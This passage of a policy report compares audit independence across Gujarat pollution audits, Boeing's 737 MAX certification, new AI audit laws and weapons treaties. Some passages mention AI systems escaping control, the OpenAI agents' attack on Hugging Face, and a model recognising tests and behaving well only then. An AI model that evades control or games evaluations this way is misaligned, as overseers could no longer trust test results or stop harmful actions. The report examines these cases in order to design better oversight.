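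### Which of the changes mattered

Every factory under the new rules got random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat checks, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still invented the readings, or secretly shared the money with the factory. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with the checks. A randomly assigned auditor who earned only 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to take the samples.

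Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, but when the bonuses started it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

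Two years may also be too short to show how well such a system would work in the long run. The staff who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors, and their work would then need checking too.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines sat in a different position from those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

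On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS had pushed its nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. The sensor had also failed on the plane's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop the problem. That flight's crew did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

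The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe in March 2017, relying heavily on authorized representatives, Boeing employees allowed to check designs against the FAA's rules on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint and supervise these representatives itself. Since 2009 Boeing had managed them, so they answered to the company whose designs they were checking.

### What Boeing's representatives knew

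The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report draws on about 600,000 pages of records, including internal messages that show in detail how information failed to reach the regulator.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
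| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives learned of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | A representative agreed to the plan |
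| 2015 | A representative asks whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a version of MCAS with more power at low speed | Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed did not know about the new version |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative warns about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues dismissed the concern, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

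FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing was not required to share its simulator result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that some of the other failures to disclose information broke no rule either. A rule that lets a manufacturer withhold a "catastrophic" test result is arguably a bigger problem than one employee who fails to report it.

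Boeing employees had identified the danger more than two years before the first crash, but they had little reason to raise it outside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the more powerful version of MCAS, told investigators that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had trusted his engineers. Like the NASA managers Vaughan studied, he seems to have approved a dangerous design without realising how dangerous it was.

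### A million dollars a plane

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which takes time and costs airlines money. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each plane sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

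Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design goal. Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require the training. Senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind people of the schedule. In 2018 a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, warned that production pressure was harming quality and said that the military would have stopped the line. According to Pierson, the general manager replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation.

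Boeing's direct losses from the grounding that followed the crashes came to about $20 billion, at least 50 times what the Southwest clause could have cost it. A company that had foreseen the crashes would therefore have paid for the training. The possible loss did not deter Boeing because the people making the decisions thought a crash very unlikely or, like Teal, lacked the information to judge.

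The FAA was not a reliable check on Boeing's representatives. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over the 787's lightning protection. In an internal survey, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

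### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have done all this work itself. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Even with that money, the FAA might have lacked the expertise, because the people who understand a new aircraft best are usually the ones who designed it. If the FAA had hired them, their knowledge would have become outdated as Boeing's designs changed.

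Delegation also had a good record. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. This makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails, but it does not prove that delegated certification works, because better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance contributed to the record. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation judged the system effective and recommended keeping it.

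The history of MCAS partly supports the defenders of delegation. In 2015 Boeing's representative asked about the single sensor, which an FAA engineer who saw only Boeing's paperwork might never have done. But the FAA could benefit from that expertise only if the representative told it what they had found. The sensible reform was therefore to keep using the company's experts but protect them from their managers.

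### The grounding and the reforms

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash. The European Union, Canada and others followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors. MAX pilots now have to train in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and it assigns advisers whom those employees can contact directly. Managers who interfere with those employees' work can be fined. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's path without a command from the pilot.

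Boeing still employs and pays its representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that some remained, particularly where managers could influence salaries or the order of layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing fault, so it provides little evidence about the new rules for checking designs.

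In 2019, the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new Boeing MAX. It began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again in September 2025.

### What makes a certificate informative

The evidence from Gujarat is stronger because the experiment had a comparison group, whereas investigators studied Boeing after a disaster, when they knew which warnings to look for. Still, both cases suggest that an inspector's independence depends less on where they work than on who can punish them for an unwelcome report. Gujarat's auditors were outsiders, but factories could replace them, and Boeing's representatives could lose pay or promotion.

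Even unpaid inspectors can face this pressure if, like Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, they need companies to invite them in. If a public body assigned inspectors at random, they would not need an invitation. But few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so this would be harder to arrange for AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. Inspectors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who face the same difficulty, and these might suit AI too.

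A central fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers, could pay auditors so that their income doesn't depend on their findings. The fee also has to cover a proper examination. If a developer can buy an audit for much less than the testing should cost, the auditor is probably skipping some of it.

Someone also has to check the inspector's work. This was easy in Gujarat because a pollution reading is a number, and another team could repeat the measurement within days. A second team could check an AI auditor's finding in the same way if it could run the same tests on the same version of the model. A judgement that a company's safety culture is sound would be much harder to check.

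Even a repeatable test can mislead if the inspected party knows when it is happening. Gujarat's factories knew the auditor's schedule and could run their filters that day, which is one reason the repeat checks were unannounced. OpenAI's Astra model often recognised that it was being tested, so a surprise visit to the company would not be enough. Testers would also need to make the test look like ordinary use, or examine records of the model's behaviour in such use.

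A product can meet a safety standard and still be dangerous if the standard leaves out the danger. Boeing and the FAA said the MAX's certification had followed the rules, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. The product can also differ from what the inspector approved. The MAX's certified design included a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and one of its representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. AI developers update their models far more often than Boeing changes a plane, so an audit of one version may soon be out of date.

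Finally, an accurate report helps only if someone acts on it. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their power and regularly did so to the worst offenders. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but it told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

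Several other countries' regulators grounded the MAX in their own airspace without waiting for the FAA. A government that can keep an AI model off its market would have a similar power when the developer's home regulator is slow or too close to the company. But it could do little about a model still being tested abroad, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

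## AI audit laws in California, Illinois and the European Union

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq (2026). Its two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire one. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year. In the European Union, officials can examine the most capable models themselves.

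### Private regulators with a state licence

The idea behind SB 813 is that private bodies can do much of the work of regulating AI if the state supervises them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set targets, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private regulators to meet them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets.

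Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused their models.

Unlike legislatures and most agencies, private regulators can pay the salaries that AI engineers expect and can revise a standard in weeks. But regulators that compete for customers may try to attract them by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark would have the government catch lenient regulators by measuring results. That should work for frequent harms, such as errors in screening job applicants, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a regulator could be lenient for years before anything went wrong.

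### How the legal shield shrank

California state senator Jerry McNerney's initial bill, from March 2025, was close to Ball's version. Under it, the attorney general would designate private certifiers. A company sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that one of them had certified the AI model involved, unless the company had caused the harm intentionally.

This shield also covered businesses that used a certified model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

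According to the committee's analysis, such a company would do better not to look for dangers, since nobody could then show that it had meant to cause harm. A certified developer would also have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required, even if it found a danger the certifier had missed. The bill's controls on the certifiers were also weak, because each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry and the attorney general could not change its plans. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

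The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a good safety standard. If the standard was poor, they saw no reason why an injured person should lose the case because the developer had followed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, also opposed the bill, despite the prospect of immunity. They complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the certifiers would leave out people from industry.

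| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats a claim for injury or property damage, unless the harm was intentional |
| After the amendments of April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, until someone produces evidence that it did not |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

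The April 2025 presumption probably offered developers less protection than it seems. A plaintiff claiming negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and under the amended bill, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it.

By June 2026, the bill no longer contained the presumption and instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Amendments in July added the wording about audits being relevant.

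According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of that wording is unclear, but an audit may help a developer in court. Judges could probably have considered an audit anyway, as the consumer lawyers argued, so very little of the legal protection remains. An audit could even help the victim, because a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would struggle to show that it had been careful. Dropping the immunity preserved the incentive that liability provides but removed developers' main reason to seek certification.

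### What California enacted

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as an expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. No IVO exists yet. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to show the agency its qualifications and the methods and benchmarks it plans to use. The agency considers whether the applicant employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It will be able to suspend or end a designation for misleading audit reports, poor cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity.

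A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a clean report but does not stop a developer from giving next year's work to a more lenient auditor, the pressure that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. A developer might still want an audit to impress customers, insurers or government buyers, or to use as evidence in court.

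AB 1405 applies more broadly, to anyone who audits the internal controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. These auditors must join a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or a company in which they have a financial interest that would compromise their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically satisfy these requirements.

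An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer therefore still has a reason to audit it leniently.

The audit report must describe any failings and suggest remedies where appropriate. It must also list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the access the company gave them, which should make a superficial audit easier to recognise. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

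State officials estimated that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 a year to cover even the lower figure. Few nonprofit testers could afford that, so the state will probably have to bear much of the cost.

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both laws, California Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines in *Executive Order N-9-26*.

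| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws. Four outside experts, including Hadfield, advised the state agencies, which published their recommendations on 18 November 2026. The recommendations would move California from Ball's voluntary model towards the compulsory one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that the state, rather than the companies, should set minimum standards, and that every AI company should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

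Under the recommendations, California would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. It would also consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State assignment would remove much of that pressure. It also has the best evidence of the recommendations, because random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

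Another recommendation is that California add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. This is less well designed because, if the surcharge rose with the fee, it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to the price of a quick one.

The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refused to act, and would limit the use of AI to design new AI. A shutdown order could have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, since they were running on systems OpenAI controlled, but only if an official had known about the attack. OpenAI did not know until six days after it ended. The shutdown power would therefore depend on better monitoring and faster reporting. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. An order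 to the developer would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied.

None of this is law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

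### State laws that bind developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most capable models and place their main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each law requires these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* has been in force since January 2026. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests.

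The attack on Hugging Face shows how little SB 53 requires developers to report. CalMatters notes that the law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, roughly defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI later disclosed more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general, but it could argue that many of them fell outside these definitions.

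New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to file a report. Unlike the other two laws, it does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the New York and Illinois laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so someone harmed because a developer ignored its own safety plan cannot sue under either law.

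Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a similar requirement, but the enacted version does not.

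Under the Illinois law, the auditor has a right to see whatever it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and explain any important departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their job. This could reveal that people under pressure to ship can overrule the safety staff. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. However, each developer chooses its own auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

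### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

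Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission's inspectors are more independent than an auditor in Illinois because the developer does not have to choose them or invite them in. But the Commission decides when to use these powers, and it has to compete with developers to hire people who can test frontier models.

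Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless they search for such evaluators and find none. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the code asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

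A system counts as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants, helps police assess evidence or acts as a safety component in a medical device. Before selling the system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

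These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards for providers were not ready.

| Law | Who examines the developer | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
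| California, SB 53 | No outside auditor required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Set by the statute, with a separate limit for repeats | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The Commission or its experts, when it chooses | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
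| EU, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | Usually the same | December 2027 and August 2028 |

A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could face a European fine of $600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### What an auditor can establish

Auditors are good at checking whether a company did what it promised, such as whether a test took place, whether an alert reached the right person and whether anyone had the authority to stop a run. The Illinois audit mainly checks this kind of compliance. But a developer can follow an inadequate plan perfectly, so a plan that left hacking tests unmonitored, as OpenAI did in July, could pass the audit.

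The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality procedures. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. An AI auditor who only reads documents could miss similar fraud.

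Establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 realistic tasks and it never tries to escape its sandbox. If the true rate of attempts were 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. A developer that runs 100,000 such tasks a day could still see almost 300 attempts every day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 300,000 runs without an attempt.

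Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. OpenAI's Astra recognised a test about half the time. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, half of the 1,000 runs provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the auditor can rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, more runs will not help. The auditor can look for other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real work, but the developer alone holds most of those records.

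Audit results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual audits and nearly threefold in six months. An annual audit can still judge a company's procedures, which change more slowly, but each important new model needs its own tests.

Few organisations can carry out AI audits. In 2025 Fathom thought that only a handful, including itself, had the expertise to qualify under SB 813. Four industry groups, in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The shortage partly explains why California's legislature enacted none of the many compulsory audits it considered. But people have less reason to train as auditors if the law doesn't require audits. By setting qualifications first, California may encourage enough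 people to become auditors for a later mandate to work. The independence rules will worsen the shortage for a while, because many of the best candidates have recently worked for a frontier developer.

Auditors also depend on developers for access. SB 813 gives an IVO no power to demand documents or access to a model, so the developer can set the conditions. Testing can cost more than a small auditor can afford, and an auditor that relies on free use of the model, as METR's investigators did, has another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

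In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which evaluators would see a developer's complete risk report, use its most capable models, and be free to publish their disagreements with the report. Under the proposal, governments could fund the evaluators directly or organise a common fund. Amodei argued in an essay that month that frontier models should face tests like those for aircraft, and that models that fail should not be released. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, such a law would also have to specify who must act on a bad result.

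### Congress and the state laws

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption.

In exchange, large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to audit them every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit requirement and the limit on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

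The draft's audit requirements are stronger than those in any state law now in force. The draft would also stop states from setting stricter rules on AI development, so California could probably not require tests during training or limit the use of AI to build new AI. Developers would gain a lasting advantage if Congress pre-empted the states and then underfunded the federal auditors.

Earlier attempts at pre-emption offered less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The Trump administration has also opposed state laws in court. According to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026), a Justice Department task force joined xAI's lawsuit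 against a Colorado AI law, and 36 state attorneys general have signed a statement against broad pre-emption.

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept review by IVOs. On 17 September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, but Obernolte hoped to get one in November and thought the House might vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A December vote would leave little time before unfinished bills lapse in January.

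The industry's main argument for one federal law is that developers cannot sensibly follow a different standard in every state. TechNet told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own audit schemes, and that the states' views of best practice might be technically incompatible. Federal proposals also differ. *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require audits for political bias in high-risk systems.

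The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models are so far very similar except for Illinois's audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), which sees a national standard emerging in practice. A developer can usually meet the strictest state's rule everywhere, because it sells the same model across the country. This will become more expensive if California alone adopts the November recommendations, but a stricter rule in California would not by itself conflict with other states' rules.

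The objection is stronger when applied to auditors' time. If five states each demanded their own tests, the few people who can run them would spend much of the year repeating work. States could avoid most of this repetition by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 already requires California's agency to follow existing standards where practicable, and to accept an audit done for another purpose if it meets the state's requirements.

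## The treaties on biological and chemical weapons

The AI laws in California, Illinois and the European Union reach only developers that do business there. Governments use treaties to restrain one another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allow an unusual comparison, because each bans a whole class of weapon but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

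| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| What members report | Laboratories, outbreaks and similar facts, in annual reports that nobody checks | Weapons, weapons factories and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Remedy for a suspected violation | A complaint to the UN Security Council | An inspection at short notice, anywhere in the country |

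### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) calls the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention "a true disarmament treaty" because it aims to eliminate the weapons. Members may not develop, make or keep microbes or toxins except in types and quantities that suit a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

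Western governments accepted these weak terms partly because they thought germs made poor weapons. President Nixon had renounced America's biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty.

For three decades the convention had no staff of its own. A support unit opened in Geneva in 2007 with three people, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007), and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The unit organises meetings and collects the annual reports, but it cannot inspect anything.

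### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of the three states that formally look after it. In April 1974, two years after signing, it created Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make civilian medicines but secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed more than 30,000 people, some of whom engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the whole programme, which ran for almost two decades in breach of the treaty.

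Other governments had an early clue in the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials did not, but they had no right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any complaint.

People inside the programme provided the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. In January 1991 the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four institutes. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied everything. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, confirmed Pasechnik's account when he defected to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military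 had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia agreed with Britain and the United States in September 1992 on visits to suspect sites, with "unlimited access", samples and interviews. The three countries visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped within a few years. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

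### Why the verification talks failed

After these revelations, members of the biological weapons treaty spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the chairman's draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required states to declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and other relevant sites. A new organisation would have visited some of those sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

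On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no rewording would make it acceptable. The United States argued that the protocol would not detect cheating and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

The American objection had some merit, because a government with a secret laboratory would not declare it. But Biopreparat hid much of its work in apparently civilian institutes of the kind the protocol's inspectors would have visited. Regular visits would at least have forced the Soviet Union to find other cover. Export controls were another obstacle, because China, Iran and others wanted the protocol to loosen them for biological equipment and Western governments refused.

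Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group whose tasks include compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reported in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the group had five negotiating days left after its August session to finish its recommendations. States still disagreed sharply about export controls. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a result, as one did in 2001.

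### How chemical inspections work

The chemical treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Each member must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and OPCW inspectors watch their destruction.

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in the declared stockpiles. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes across all countries. The treaty's final deadline was 2012, which Russia missed by five years and the United States by eleven. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty.

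The OPCW also inspects civilian industry to check that nobody diverts chemicals with legitimate uses into weapons. The rules are strictest for substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and looser for bulk chemicals such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits a year among nearly 5,000 plants. That averages about one visit per plant every 20 years, though plants handling more dangerous chemicals get more.

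Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are limited to sites that a government has declared. To reach undeclared sites, any member can request a challenge inspection under Article IX, which lets the OPCW inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive in the country 12 hours after giving notice. The state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so a violator could have five days to clean up. The state may also cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

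### The inspection nobody has requested

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States has accused Iran of violations for years without asking for one.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it, and it might demand an inspection of the accuser in return. The threat of inspection may still deter violators even if nobody carries it out, because they can't be sure that the next accusation won't lead to an inspection. But the threat weakens each time a government makes a serious accusation without requesting an inspection.

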